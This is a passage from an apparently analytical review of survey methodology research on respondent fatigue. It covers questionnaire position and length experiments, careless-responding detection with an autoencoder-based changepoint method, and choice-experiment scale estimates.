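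This would account for most of the results, including the null finding for personality scales, but not all of them. Reports of durable goods and loans barely declined in similar interviews in Liberia and Malawi, and the lower ratings that Berenbon and colleagues found did not save respondents any time.

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Position effects showed up as lower totals and averages, whereas Bowling and colleagues looked at whether scales still correlated as they should with other people's reports. If everyone rated everything half a point lower at the end of a questionnaire, the average would fall by half a point, but people's ranking and the correlation with their partners' reports would stay the same. Bowling and colleagues' null result is therefore reassuring for a psychologist comparing how conscientious people are, but much less so for a statistician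 estimating how much food a country eats.

The claims handler's written reason is more like an open list than like a personality item. Nothing on the screen reminds her what to mention, and each point she leaves out saves her some typing. If a rejection also requires a second form, she has the same incentive as someone who fails to mention a transfer.

A sharper test would randomly assign people to get the filter questions in either the grouped or the interleafed format, and either early or late in the questionnaire. If the losses in late positions disappeared in the grouped format, where people can't foresee the follow-ups, avoidance would be the cause. If they remained, failing memory or attention would be more plausible, along with a general wish to finish. None of the experiments described here randomised both format and position.

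## Experiments that change the length of the whole questionnaire

Moving a block of questions to the end of a survey shows what happens when people reach it later, but survey designers more often have to decide whether to ask extra questions at all. To study the effect of adding questions, researchers randomly assign people to a longer or shorter version of a questionnaire. They compare answers to the questions that both versions contain, since the extra questions may be harder or duller than the rest.

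Announced length, the time or number of questions that people expect, affects who agrees to start. It may also affect their answers, if people who expect a long survey save their effort. Experienced length, the number of questions people have already worked through, can affect how they answer the rest. Most experiments change both at once, because researchers who add 15 minutes of questions usually mention it in the invitation. Random assignment makes the two invited groups alike, but if the longer version puts some people off, the groups that answer will differ in more than survey length.

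### Announced length and who starts

In Galesic and Bosnjak's web survey in Croatia, fewer people started the questionnaire when the announced time was longer. Hanson and colleagues report that 75% started when it was 10 minutes, 65% when it was 20 and 62% when it was 30. The share fell by ten percentage points with the first increase and only three with the second, so perhaps people think of anything over a quarter of an hour as "long". Fatigue from the questionnaire can't explain any of the difference, because nobody had answered a question yet.

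Hanson and colleagues also cite a web survey by Marcus and colleagues in which 31% of people responded to a 91-item version and 19% to a 359-item version. Evidence from paper surveys is less consistent. Rolstad and colleagues reviewed 25 paper surveys and found a significantly lower response rate for the longer questionnaire in only six.

Researchers can separate the effect of actual length from that of announced length by changing the questionnaire but not the announcement. Sandelin (2022), in *The effects of questionnaire length on response rate, non-response bias*, did this with 8,000 residents of Gothenburg. Half received 205 questions and half received 149, and both groups read that the survey would take about half an hour. The response rate was 45.8% for the longer version and 48.5% for the shorter one.

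That gap came entirely from people who answered on paper (34.7% against 37.5%), while about 11% of each group answered online. People holding the booklet could see that it had 16 pages rather than 12, so giving both groups the same announcement didn't fully hide the difference in length. But people chose how to answer, and those who answered online may have been more patient to begin with.

The longer version also changed who responded. Among people aged 16 to 29, the response rate was 34% for the longer version and 38% for the shorter one, while among those aged 30 to 49 it was about the same for both. In the north-east of the city, where people were already least likely to respond, it was 29% for the longer version and 34% for the shorter one, although the differences between districts were only marginally significant. A longer questionnaire can therefore make a sample less representative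 even if everyone who responds answers carefully.

The claims handler can't decline her queue, however long it looks in the morning, so start rates don't help much to predict what she will do. The length she experiences matters more.

### Fifty minutes against thirty-five

The European Social Survey, which measures attitudes in about 30 countries, has traditionally used face-to-face interviews of about an hour. Its designers wanted to know whether they would have to shorten the questionnaire if people filled it in themselves. In 2021, Hanson and colleagues sent invitations to 4,000 Austrian households. Half the invitations were for the full 274 questions and said they would take 50 minutes, and half were for a 182-question version and said it would take 35 minutes. On average, both versions took about ten minutes longer than announced.

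The response rate was 34% for the longer version and 38% for the shorter one. Among people who answered online, 12% broke off the longer version and 13% the shorter one, even though the longer version gave them up to 92 more opportunities to leave. The two samples were similar in age, sex, education and employment.

The answers were similar too. Of the 121 closed questions that everyone received, people skipped an average of 3.4 in the longer version and 3.2 in the shorter one. Hanson and colleagues also checked whether people who agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish disagreed that they would be ashamed of a gay relative. Careless answers would weaken the negative correlation between these two statements, but it was, if anything, slightly stronger in the longer version (−0.64 against −0.58).

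The result for skipped questions is less precise than it looks because a few people skipped a great many. The true effect of the longer version could be anything from about 0.8 fewer skipped questions per person to 1.1 more, and the latter would be an increase of about a third.

The evidence from a 21-item scale of personal values is better. The scale was in the final section of both versions, so people with the longer questionnaire had faced up to 92 more questions before reaching it. If they had started rating every item much the same, their ratings would have varied less. Hanson and colleagues measured this variation by dividing the standard deviation of each person's ratings by their mean. The result averaged 0.43 in the longer version and 0.42 in the shorter one, and the samples were large enough that a true fall of more than a few per cent is unlikely.

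Sandelin's results on answer quality agree with this. The share of questions left blank differed by only 0.3 percentage points between the two versions. The question about household income takes some thought and came in the last part of the questionnaire, but its relation to earlier answers, such as how often people went to restaurants, was equally close in both versions.

Hanson and colleagues warn that their survey had unusual advantages. Every household received €5 in advance, each respondent got a voucher for €10 or €25 at the end, and the invitation carried the name of an academic institute. The questionnaire also had relatively few questions that led to follow-up questions, so answering no saved little time.

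### A telephone interview in two halves

*Data Quality in Telephone Surveys and the Effect of Questionnaire Length* (Roberts, Eva and colleagues, 2010) compared telephone interviews of 60, 45 and 30 minutes in Germany, Hungary, Poland and Switzerland, with less reassuring results. But the "30-minute" interview was only the first half of a longer one. Interviewers then asked that group for a second half-hour, which contained the 46 well-being questions used in the comparison. From this group, the analysis included only people who gave the second interview on a separate occasion.

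The three groups therefore reached the well-being questions after 141, 86 and 36 other questions. The design is closer to a position experiment with a break than to a comparison of long and short questionnaires.

People in the 60-minute group chose the first and last options more often than people in the split group. On scales where only the end points had labels, they chose the last point 19% of the time, compared with 15% in the split group. They were no more likely to repeat the same rating within a block of items or to agree with statements. The split group chose the midpoint more often (28% compared with 23%).

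Roberts and colleagues treat answers at the ends of a scale as a sign of satisficing, and suggest that people may have chosen midpoints in a second conversation out of politeness. That is possible, but people who choose the ends less will often choose the middle instead. Researchers who count midpoints as a sign of low effort would conclude from the same data that the split group answered worse.

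The groups also differed in health, which could affect their answers about well-being. In the split group, 53% described their health as good or very good, compared with 67% in the 60-minute group. One set of questions asked how often people had felt depressed or lonely in the past week, and healthy people have good reason to choose the first option, "none or almost none of the time". When Roberts and colleagues adjusted for health, social activity and political interest, the gap in first-option answers on fully labelled scales shrank by a third and was no longer clearly more than chance. The gap on scales labelled only at the ends remained, and it is the study's best evidence that people answered differently after more questions.

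### Careless answers, a short phone survey and an automated interviewer

In *The Effects of Questionnaire Length and Behavioral Consequences on Careless Responding*, Gibson and Bowling ran two randomised experiments to test whether longer questionnaires make people answer carelessly and whether a reward or punishment prevents it. They report "some support" for an effect of length and consistent support for an effect of rewards and punishments.

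If long questionnaires make answers worse by reducing motivation, a reward should help most in the long version. Gibson and Bowling found very limited support for this. One explanation is that many careless people are careless from the first page, so a reward helps at any length. But showing that a reward works better in one version takes far more participants than showing that it works at all, so their result is only weak evidence against falling motivation as the cause.

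In Malawi, Torrisi, Banda and colleagues randomly assigned people to phone interviews of 10, 20 or 30 minutes. According to Greenleaf and colleagues, completion was above 94% at every length, and neither item nonresponse nor age heaping (giving a rounded age, such as 40 for someone who is 38) varied with length.

This seems to contradict the phone experiment in Ethiopia, in which mothers reported a less varied diet when the questions came 15 minutes later, but both results could be right. A mother who forgets that she ate eggs answers "no", so her error doesn't show up as item nonresponse. Giving one's age also doesn't require recalling everything one did yesterday.

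Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, replaced the human interviewer with software that transcribes speech, uses a large language model to choose a response and reads it aloud. They randomly gave members of an American survey panel either 123 questions or 46. Only 41 people answered at least one question, and 30 of them finished. The completion rate was 57% for the long version and 73% for the two versions together. This is weak evidence even about completion, especially since some of the researchers developed the system. They didn't compare answer quality between the versions.

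People who finished gave the two versions similar ratings at the end of the call. In a follow-up call several days later, people who had received the short version were more positive, even about how natural the software's voice sounded, although both groups had heard the same software. The results may differ because the follow-up also reached some people who had quit. The difference could also be due to chance, since the follow-up included only 24 people.

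Automated interviewers could nevertheless be useful for studying response fatigue. In Liberia and Malawi, Jeong and colleagues couldn't separate respondents' fatigue from interviewers' fatigue. Software reads question 123 the same way it reads question 1, so any decline in the answers would have to come from the respondent.

### Whether a break restores the answers

In the Greek candidate survey by Andreadis and Kartsounidou, the break came after only nine questions, too early to relieve much fatigue. Yet the clearest gain came near the beginning of the second part, where candidates had to name the country's most important problems. They wrote a median of 62 characters with the break and 48 without it.

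A more likely explanation is that the candidates who came back for the second part were keener. Only 20% of those invited to the split survey completed both parts, compared with a 35% completion rate for the undivided survey.

The results for midpoint answers are also inconclusive. After a break, the Greek candidates chose "neither agree nor disagree" less often in one section (14% against 17%), but the people Roberts and colleagues interviewed chose midpoints more often. If the break made both groups less tired, midpoints can't be a sign of fatigue in both surveys.

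Splitting a questionnaire also tends to reduce the number of people who finish it. In a Swiss experiment by Roberts and colleagues, 50% of eligible people completed the first half-hour interview but only 27% completed both halves, compared with 38% who completed the single 60-minute interview. Hanson and colleagues cite an experiment by Peytchev and colleagues in which one 30-minute survey also got a better response than two 15-minute parts.

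These experiments therefore provide little evidence that a break restores the quality of answers. To find out, researchers would have to recruit people who had all agreed to two sittings and randomise whether the break came before or after the questions of interest.

### Why length can look harmless when position does not

Adding questions to a survey delays only the questions that come after them. Suppose two versions share 150 questions, and the longer one has 50 more after the hundredth. Only the last 50 shared questions come later in the longer version. If the delay raises their skipping rate by 3 percentage points, the average over all 150 rises by only 1 point. In Gothenburg, the first part was identical in both versions and most of the extra questions came towards the end, so many of the shared questions hardly moved.

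Questions that keep the same position in the short and long versions can test whether people ration their effort when they expect a long survey. Equally good answers to these questions in both versions are not evidence against fatigue, because people have answered the same number of questions by that point.

Both versions may also be long enough to tire people. If effort falls during the first 20 minutes and then levels off, a 35-minute and a 50-minute questionnaire will produce equally poor answers at the end. Hanson and colleagues deliberately chose two long versions because a questionnaire of under 30 minutes would have lost too much of the survey. But effort doesn't always level off. In Liberia and Malawi, people who had already answered questions for more than an hour still reported less after a further delay of under half an hour.

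Finally, the people most likely to tire may never start the longer version. If everyone who answered the longer Austrian questionnaire would also have answered the shorter one, about 11% of the shorter one's respondents would not have answered the longer one. If, for illustration, those people skipped 6 questions each on the shorter one, the others skipped an average of about 2.85, and the longer questionnaire added about half a skipped question per person instead of 0.2. Position experiments avoid this problem when everyone receives the same invitation.

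The table shows which of these explanations could apply to the experiments that compared answers between versions and found little or mixed evidence of a decline.

| Experiment | Shared questions hardly moved | Even the shorter version was long | Reluctant people stayed away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues, Austria | Possible for some questions, but not for the values scale | Yes, about 45 minutes in practice | Possible, since response to the longer version was 4 points lower |
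| Sandelin, Gothenburg | Yes, for many questions | Probably, with 149 questions | Possible, since response to the longer version was 3 points lower |
| Roberts and colleagues, four countries | No, 36 to 141 questions came first | No, the split group had answered only 36 questions since its break | Possible, and the split group also had to agree to a second interview |
| Torrisi and colleagues, Malawi | Possible | No, the shortest interview took 10 minutes | Unlikely, with completion above 94% |

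The choice of outcome measure may matter more than these differences in design. Position effects were clearest for things that people could leave out, such as foods, gifts to relatives and household activities. The length experiments mainly counted blank answers or checked whether ratings were varied and consistent. A length experiment that asked people to list what they had bought might well find a decline.

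The European Social Survey decided to keep its full questionnaire, partly because of the Austrian results. That seems reasonable for a survey made up mostly of attitude questions with few follow-ups, but the same results would be a poor justification for adding 15 minutes to a survey of what households eat.

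## Item-by-item records of when respondents stop trying

Suppose that by the last page of a 300-item questionnaire, 30% of answers are careless. Every respondent might be answering three items in ten without thinking, or 30% of respondents might have stopped reading at some earlier point while the rest still read as carefully as ever. Experiments on position and length compare groups, so they would find the same fall in the average either way.

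If some respondents stop trying at a point that researchers can find, the researchers can keep those respondents' earlier answers and discard the later ones. If everyone's effort declines gradually, no part of the record is unaffected, and a shorter questionnaire would improve everyone's answers. To tell which is happening, researchers need a record of how each person answers from one item to the next.

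### Faster answers towards the end

Average response times reveal little about when a respondent stops trying. In *Fast Times and Easy Questions*, Yan and Tourangeau (2008) analysed how long more than 10,000 people took to answer 173 questions across four web surveys. People took about 10 seconds per question. The statistical model controlled for features that make a question slow to answer, such as the number of clauses, words per clause and answer options. After these adjustments, people answered about 7% faster in each successive quarter of the questionnaire, which made them about 19%, or two seconds per question, faster in the last quarter than in the first.

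This result would appear if everyone sped up from 10 seconds to 8, or if one person in eight dropped to 2 seconds while the other seven stayed at 10. So few people can have this effect because the model averages the logarithms of the times, which gives very short times extra weight. Only the people taking 2 seconds would clearly have stopped reading the questions.

Yan and Tourangeau caution that they didn't vary the order of the questions. Their model controls for the number of words, but the late questions may have been easier in ways it didn't measure.

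### Open answers that nobody can interpret

Human readers can often tell whether answers to open questions got worse. *Effects of Respondent and Survey Characteristics on the Response Quality* (Schmidt, Gummer and Roßmann, 2020) used 29 German web surveys from 2009 to 2015, with about 32,500 respondents. Every survey asked people to name the most important political problem facing Germany, but on a later screen in some surveys than in others. Coders counted an answer as interpretable if it named a problem, such as unemployment, and as uninterpretable if it was a refusal, "don't know" or a string like "asdf". About 88% of the answers were interpretable.

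When the question came later, people gave fewer interpretable answers and spent less time on it. Among people with little interest in politics, the estimated share of interpretable answers was about 8 percentage points lower at the latest position than at the earliest, and the estimated time spent was 36% lower. Schmidt and colleagues found no evidence that later answers were shorter. However, length can easily miss this kind of decline, since "don't know" is longer than "taxes", and the length estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a fall of about a fifth.

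Schmidt and colleagues found that late placement narrowed the gap between people with a strong interest in politics and uninterested people. The strongly interested had nearly four times the odds of giving an interpretable answer at the earliest position, but only about 2.3 times the odds at the latest. The researchers had expected the gap to widen, because satisficing theory predicts that late placement should do most harm among people who don't care about the topic. One possible reason it narrowed is that many uninterested people never made much effort, so their effort could not fall as far.

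However, the position of the question varied only between surveys, so the evidence about it comes from 29 surveys rather than 32,500 people. Most of them asked it early, so the few that asked it late have a large influence on the result, and those few may have differed in other ways. The model adjusts for the type of panel and for how close the survey was to a federal election, but not for everything in the news, and almost anyone can name a problem when a single crisis fills the headlines.

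### Where people look, and when it changes

The eye-tracking experiment by Casella and colleagues gives a rough idea of when behaviour changes within a questionnaire. The time students spent looking at the response options, like most other gaze measures, typically fell between the beginning and the middle and then levelled off. The middle measurement covered items 21 to 25 of the 44-item questionnaire and items 63 to 67 of the 134-item one.

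The measures dropped early and then levelled off, which looks more like students learning where the options are than like steadily growing fatigue. If each item tired the students by a similar amount, the measures should have kept falling until item 134. Casella and colleagues mention habituation and growing familiarity with the format among the possible reasons.

Of the 13 measures tested, only the average and the shortest fixation duration changed over time in significantly different ways in the longer and shorter questionnaires, after correction for the number of tests. The total time respondents spent fixating on the options fell by about the same amount in both.

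Casella and colleagues also trained algorithms to identify which questionnaire a student was answering from gaze records for the last five items. The best one was right 73% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the longer questionnaire. They take this as a sign that the two questionnaires elicit different gaze behaviour, which is true, but length may not be the reason. The options ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" in one questionnaire and from "very false for me" to "very true for me" in the other, so the algorithm may have learned how people look at different labels. Running the same test on the first five items, before either questionnaire could have tired anyone, would help to settle this. If the algorithm did equally well there, its accuracy on the last five items would not be evidence of fatigue.

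### Growth within the same person

Bowling, Gibson and colleagues (2021), in *Will the questions ever end?*, looked for increases in carelessness within each person, using that person's earlier answers as the baseline. Someone who was careless from the first page therefore doesn't count as having tired, although she would lower the average quality of the late answers.

Carelessness grew as participants worked through the questionnaire. Casella and colleagues, who cite this research, list fatigue, boredom and a sense of having already made enough effort as likely reasons. A respondent may feel she has done enough without being tired, for example if she thinks 200 answers are a fair return for what the researchers are offering her.

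The research also produced an estimate of how long an online questionnaire can be, which Welz and Alfons (2023) quote in *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore*. If at least 90% of participants are to answer no more than 20% of the items carelessly, the questionnaire should have at most 176 items. This standard is quite lenient, since it allows one participant in ten to answer more than 35 of the 176 items carelessly and everyone else to answer up to 35 carelessly. The 176th item is therefore not the point at which people give up, and a researcher who can tolerate only half as many careless answers needs a shorter questionnaire.

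Bowling and colleagues also examined warnings and supervised settings, with mixed results. Welz and Alfons cite the study as evidence that threatening punishment can prevent or at least delay carelessness, but add that Bowling and colleagues advise against threats where researchers want to stay on good terms with participants. If warnings had worked consistently, that would have been strong evidence that people can still answer carefully late in a questionnaire but choose not to. The mixed results are also compatible with people becoming less able to answer carefully.

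An increase in careless answering within people also does not establish that each person declines gradually. If 100 people each stop trying abruptly, at different items, the average of their records will slope smoothly even though no individual record does.

### Locating the item at which a person changes

Welz and Alfons developed CODERS ("careless onset detection in extensive rating-scale surveys"), a method for finding the item at which an individual respondent stops trying. It scores every answer in two ways and then searches for a point where the scores shift.

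The first score comes from an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. For a 300-item personality questionnaire that measures 30 narrow traits, such as anxiety and modesty, the network compresses a person's 300 answers into 30 numbers and rebuilds all 300 from them. To do this, it has to learn which answers usually go together. For example, people who say they worry a lot also tend to say they get stressed easily. The network reconstructs a careful answer fairly well because it usually fits the person's other answers, but it reconstructs a random answer badly because the other answers don't predict it.

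The error for each answer is:

error = ((answer − reconstruction) ÷ (number of answer options − 1))²

If a respondent ticks 5 on a five-point scale and the network's reconstruction is 2.2, the difference is 2.8, or 0.7 of the scale's range of 4. The error is therefore 0.7² = 0.49. If she had ticked 2, the error would have been (−0.2 ÷ 4)² = 0.0025. Dividing by the range makes errors on five-point and seven-point scales comparable, and squaring gives large differences much more weight than small ones.

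A single large error means little, because careful people also have quirks, such as being anxious about everything except flying. In the individual records that Welz and Alfons describe, the errors averaged about 0.02 in stretches that looked careful and 0.08 to 0.10 in stretches that looked random. These averages correspond to typical misses of about half a point and a little over one point on a five-point scale, a difference that shows up only over many items.

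The network is less useful for detecting people who tick the same option every time or repeat a pattern, so a second score covers them. Each answer's score is the length of the longest run of a repeated pattern that includes it, or 1 if there is no such run. For example, when the method looks for patterns of two in the answers 1-2-1-2-1-4-3-5-4-5-4, the first four answers repeat 1-2 and the last four repeat 5-4, so each of those eight scores 4 and the three in between score 1. The method tries every pattern length from one up to the number of answer options and keeps the highest score for each answer.

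This method catches many patterns that a simple check for straightlining misses, but on a five-point scale it looks only for patterns of at most five answers. Welz and Alfons consider longer patterns unlikely, although a simple zigzag down the page (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 and back to 1) repeats only every eight answers. The method would have to detect it through the reconstruction errors instead.

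The last step is a changepoint test, which Shao and Zhang developed for data recorded over time. For every item, the test compares the average of the two scores before that item with their average after it, adjusting for how much the scores fluctuate. If the largest adjusted difference exceeds a critical value, the method reports a changepoint at that item. Welz and Alfons recommend a significance level of 1% or stricter, so the test should wrongly flag at most about one careful respondent in a hundred.

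Two simulated respondents illustrate this. One began to answer at random at item 183, and the method put the change at item 181. The other began to repeat 1-3 at item 245, and the method put the change at exactly that item.

### How well it works on simulated respondents

Welz and Alfons tested the method on simulated respondents because nobody knows when a real respondent stopped trying. Each simulated group had 500 people answering 300 personality items, with correlations between the items taken from real data. Some respondents turned careless at a random item between 30 and 270 and stayed careless until the end. Of the careless respondents, a quarter picked options at random, a quarter picked only the two extremes, a quarter straightlined, and a quarter repeated a pattern.

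The method missed between 18% and 26% of the careless respondents, depending on the significance level. When it detected someone, its estimate of where the change occurred was off by two or three items on average. It rarely flagged careful respondents unless most of the sample was careless. These are overall figures, and the results differed greatly between kinds of carelessness.

| What the simulated person did after the change | How the method performed |
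|---|---|
| Ticked one option or repeated a pattern | Found nearly everyone |
| Picked only the two extreme options | Found most, and nearly everyone who changed in the second half |
| Picked any option at random | Missed more than half overall, and about 75% of those who changed in the first half |
| Picked at random among the three middle options | Found very few |
| Became careful again later | Generally failed |

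Random answers are hardest to detect when they begin early. Welz and Alfons suggest that this is because the network needs enough careful answers to learn from. The summary of each person's answers may also be a problem. It reduces all 300 answers to 30 numbers, so if a person answers 250 of them at random, the summary is mostly noise, and the network will reconstruct even her careful first 50 answers badly. That would reduce the contrast that the test is meant to detect.

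Temporary carelessness is a more serious gap. The method looks for one lasting change, so it doesn't suit someone who stops reading for 40 items and then returns to the task. Welz and Alfons cite earlier research on people whose attention comes and goes in this way. The method is also less effective on short questionnaires. With 60 items, it found very few random respondents, although it still found nearly everyone who straightlined or repeated a pattern. A claims handler who answers 60 reasoning prompts a day would produce a long enough record within a week, but her reasons are text, and these scores weren't designed for text.

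### What it found in 21,000 personality questionnaires

Welz and Alfons then applied the method to data that Johnson published in 2005, from about 21,000 people who had completed a 300-item personality questionnaire online. Johnson had already removed 1,455 people for straightlining, about 6.5% of the sample that Welz and Alfons use as their baseline. The method flagged 181 of the remaining people at the strictest significance level, 0.1%, and 856 at the 1% level, or 3.8% of the baseline sample. The changes came at about item 145 on average, with the earliest at item 15 and the latest at item 294.

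Some of these people will be false alarms. If nearly all of the 21,000 were careful, a 1% error rate would flag about 210 of them by mistake, a quarter of the 856. At the 0.1% level, about 21 of the 181 would be mistakes. But the simulations suggest that the method misses most people who start answering at random early. The 3.8% is therefore the share of records with a detectable change, and the true share of people who became careless could be higher or lower.

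Two older indicators flagged almost entirely different people from those with changepoints. Personal reliability, which checks whether a person's answers to two halves of the same scales agree, flagged 140. Psychometric antonyms, which check whether a person gives opposite answers to items that most people answer in opposite ways, flagged 284. Only 34 of these cases also had a changepoint at the 1% level (10 for personal reliability and 24 for antonyms, with one person in both counts). Welz and Alfons explain that the older indicators detect people who are careless overall, whereas their method detects a change. One person flagged by the antonym check had one of the highest average reconstruction errors in the sample, but the errors were high throughout, so there was no change to detect. Their explanation is reasonable, but with so little overlap, the older indicators can't confirm that the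 people with changepoints were careless.

Welz and Alfons report that most of the people their method flagged seem to have started attentively and become careless. Other records show that a changepoint doesn't always mark the start of carelessness. One person's errors averaged 0.095 up to item 63 and 0.024 afterwards, so this person apparently began carelessly and then started to pay attention. Another seems to have answered at random until item 58 and then switched to repeating patterns, with runs of up to 31 answers. A third repeated 5-5-3-3-3 for the first half of the questionnaire, then switched at item 142 to variations such as 1-1-3-3-3, without reading the items in either half.

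The experiments that compared people's own ratings with their partners' found no decline after 300 items, which may be partly because only a few respondents became careless. If one in ten were answering at random by the end, a correlation of 0.50 between the two sets of ratings would fall to about 0.45, a drop too small for even the larger of those experiments to detect reliably.

### A sudden stop or a slow decline

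The method's accuracy in finding sudden changes doesn't show that real respondents become careless suddenly. The method assumes a single lasting shift, and Welz and Alfons programmed their simulated respondents to shift suddenly.

A person whose attention fades steadily from item 1 to item 300 will also have lower errors in the first half of her record than in the second. If the difference is large enough, the test will flag her and report a particular item as the point of change, probably near the middle. The average change point, around item 145, doesn't help distinguish steady fading from abrupt stopping, because people who stopped abruptly at random points would also average about 150. The wide spread, from item 15 to item 294, is harder to explain if everyone fades steadily at the same rate, but it could still come from people who fade at different times, or from false alarms.

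Repeated patterns are the best evidence for sudden change. Someone who begins to tick 1-3-1-3 has adopted a different way of answering, and it is hard to see how she could do this gradually. Random-looking answers are much more ambiguous, because reading every second item could produce the same average error as reading every item half-heartedly. Most of the people flagged in Johnson's data gave random-looking answers, since he had already removed the worst straightliners.

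Researchers could test this more directly by fitting both a step and a slope to each person's errors and checking which better predicts that person's errors on items left out of the fitting. They would also need to give each respondent the items in a different random order. Everyone in Johnson's data answered in the same order, so a run of items that many people find confusing could raise their errors at the same place even if nobody had stopped trying.

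Until someone does this, researchers should be careful about deleting everything after a changepoint. Welz and Alfons suggest treating those answers as missing, which keeps the careful part of a record that older methods would discard entirely. This is an improvement if the respondent did stop trying at that point. If she lost effort gradually, the deletion leaves in some of her poor answers and removes some of her good ones. In either case, the remaining late answers come disproportionately from people who kept their concentration, which is the same survivorship problem that arises when tired people quit.

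## Surveys that repeat the same task many times in one sitting

Respondents in Johnson's personality data answered 300 different items in a fixed order. Other surveys repeat one task with new details each time. If the details appear in random order, the third task and the thirtieth are equally hard on average, so any difference in the answers must come from the tasks the person has already done.

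Researchers have mostly failed to find fatigue when people repeatedly choose between options, even though thirty rounds of the same task ought to bore people and should make fatigue easy to detect. Answers do change when a yes leads to follow-up questions, but perhaps for reasons other than fatigue.

### Thirty pairs of presidential candidates

In a choice experiment, people pick between options that differ in several attributes, such as two train journeys with different prices and durations. Researchers use many such choices to work out how much each attribute matters. Political scientists use a version called a conjoint experiment. An extra choice task adds data at almost no cost, so researchers are tempted to include many.

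In early 2015, a team of political scientists tested how many tasks people can manage by showing them 30 pairs of hypothetical candidates for US president. Each respondent was randomly assigned to see between 4 and 20 attributes of each candidate. Everyone saw education and party, and the other attributes could include income, views on abortion and favourite sport. The main sample was 4,921 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, who received $1.25 each.

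If people stop reading, education and party should predict their choices less well. The researchers measured how much each attribute changed a candidate's chance of being chosen, and how much of the variation in choices the two attributes together explained.

| Measure | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of education, in percentage points | 18.6 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| Effect of party, in percentage points | 26.3 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
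| Variation in choices explained by both | 10.4% | 7.9% | 7.5% |

Explained variation fell by more than a quarter, but nearly all of the drop came between the first and second tasks, which is too soon for fatigue to be the cause. Perhaps people began to look at the other attributes once they knew the layout. That would make education and party weaker predictors even if people were reading more carefully than before.

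A large decline after the second task is unlikely. If one respondent in ten had switched to answering at random between task 2 and task 30, both effects would have shrunk by a tenth, to 13.7 and 21.4 points. The education result is close to the size this would predict, but the party result isn't. Each estimate has a standard error of about one point, so a smaller share of respondents could have started answering at random without a detectable change in the results.

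Most people can't have been saving effort by always picking their preferred party's candidate, because the effects of age, military service and policy positions held up, not just the effect of party. Some people may have done this, which is a more awkward possibility because their choices would be very easy to predict and the party effect would hold up however little they read.

Hardly anyone on Mechanical Turk quit during the 30 tasks, which removes the survivorship problem. But these respondents were experienced survey-takers and wanted to be paid. The researchers got similar results from 1,613 members of a commercial survey panel, who had less practice. The researchers expect fatigue to come sooner with unfamiliar subjects, such as the details of a complex policy.

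Respondents' workload also depends on how much information each task contains, since comparing candidates on 20 attributes takes more reading than comparing them on four. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues studied this in *Beyond the breaking point*, using choices among Senate candidates or hotel rooms.

### How researchers estimate randomness in choices

Transport researchers, who use choice experiments to work out what people would pay for a faster journey, usually look for fatigue as a growth in random error. They assume that each option gets a score in the respondent's mind and that she picks the one with the highest score:

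score in task t = scale in task t × value of the option's attributes + random error

The value of the attributes is a weighted sum, with one weight per minute of travel and another per dollar of toll. The random error has the same spread in every task, so a higher scale means that the attributes influence choices more relative to chance. Only relative scale matters, so researchers set the first task's scale to 1. They then find the weights and remaining scales that make people's choices most probable.

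With two options, the standard model (called a logit) gives:

chance of choosing the better option = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−scale × difference in value))

Suppose one journey is better than another by 1 unit of value. People choose the better one 62% of the time at a scale of 0.5, 73% at 1 and 88% at 2. At 0, they choose at random. If people choose the better journey less reliably in task 12 than in task 1, and the differences between the journeys are no smaller, the estimated scale for task 12 will be below 1.

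Extra randomness of this kind makes the estimated value of an hour's travel less precise but doesn't push it up or down. That value is the weight on time divided by the weight on cost, and the randomness changes the scale of both weights by the same factor, which cancels out. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, found that allowing the scale to vary between tasks changed the value of an hour from $11.45 to $11.44 in one sample of drivers in Atlanta. By contrast, when people leave foods out of a spending survey, they bias the total downward.

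### Nine samples of travellers

In 2012, Hess and two colleagues, including Andrew Daly, re-examined whether the field was right to worry about fatigue. Much of the worry came from a 1994 paper by Bradley and Daly, in which the scale fell significantly over up to 16 choices. The 2012 study used five surveys from four countries, divided into nine samples, all with the tasks in random order. The researchers doubt that earlier studies always randomised the order. Without random ordering, an easy first task could look like the start of a decline.

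The table shows the scale in the last task relative to the first, so 1 means no change. The simple model assumes that everyone has the same preferences, so it counts differences in taste as randomness. The mixed model allows people to care about time and cost to different degrees.

| Sample | People | Tasks | Scale in last task, simple model | Scale in last task, mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
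| Atlanta toll road, first sample | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Atlanta toll road, second sample | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Atlanta toll road, third sample | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Rail cost, time and safety | 397 | 15 | 1.61 | 0.87 |
| Danish commuters | 472 | 8 | 1.21 | 2.91 |
| Danish non-commuters | 1,725 | 8 | 0.61 | 1.97 |
| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 | 1.78 |
| Sydney non-commuters | 205 | 16 | 1.09 | 1.68 |
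| Commuters in another Australian city | 304 | 16 | 1.31 | 1.71 |

Five of these 18 estimates are above 1 by more than chance would easily produce, and only one is clearly below 1. Hess and colleagues conclude that concerns about fatigue are "possibly overstated", and that learning is more visible than fatigue. The first conclusion seems right for surveys of this length. But the estimates are unstable, and in three of the samples the two models disagree about whether choices became more or less random.

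The only clear fall in scale was among Danish non-commuters. In the first task, so many of them chose the option on the left that travel time had no detectable influence. That made their choices easy to predict, so the scale was high. It dropped to 0.35 in the second task, as fewer people defaulted to the left. People probably started comparing the options at that point, although a drop in scale would normally be read as a drop in quality. A high scale, like a high consistency score, can therefore result from people answering without thinking.

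Comparing later tasks only with the first can also hide fatigue. If people do badly on the first task because the format is new, they can get worse later and still look better than when they started. In the last sample in the table, the scale in the simple model averaged 1.51 in tasks 9 to 12 and 1.37 in tasks 13 to 16. This drop could be the start of fatigue, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell, and the Sydney commuters' scale rose slightly over the same tasks.

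### How learning can hide fatigue

Like the position experiments, the scale shows only a net effect, in this case of learning and fatigue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fatigue lowers the scale by 0.02 at every task from the second onwards. Learning adds 0.10 at the second task, 0.08 at the third, 0.06 at the fourth, 0.04 at the fifth, 0.02 at the sixth and nothing after that. The scale then rises from 1 to 1.20 by the fifth task, stays there for the sixth, and falls back to 1 by the sixteenth.

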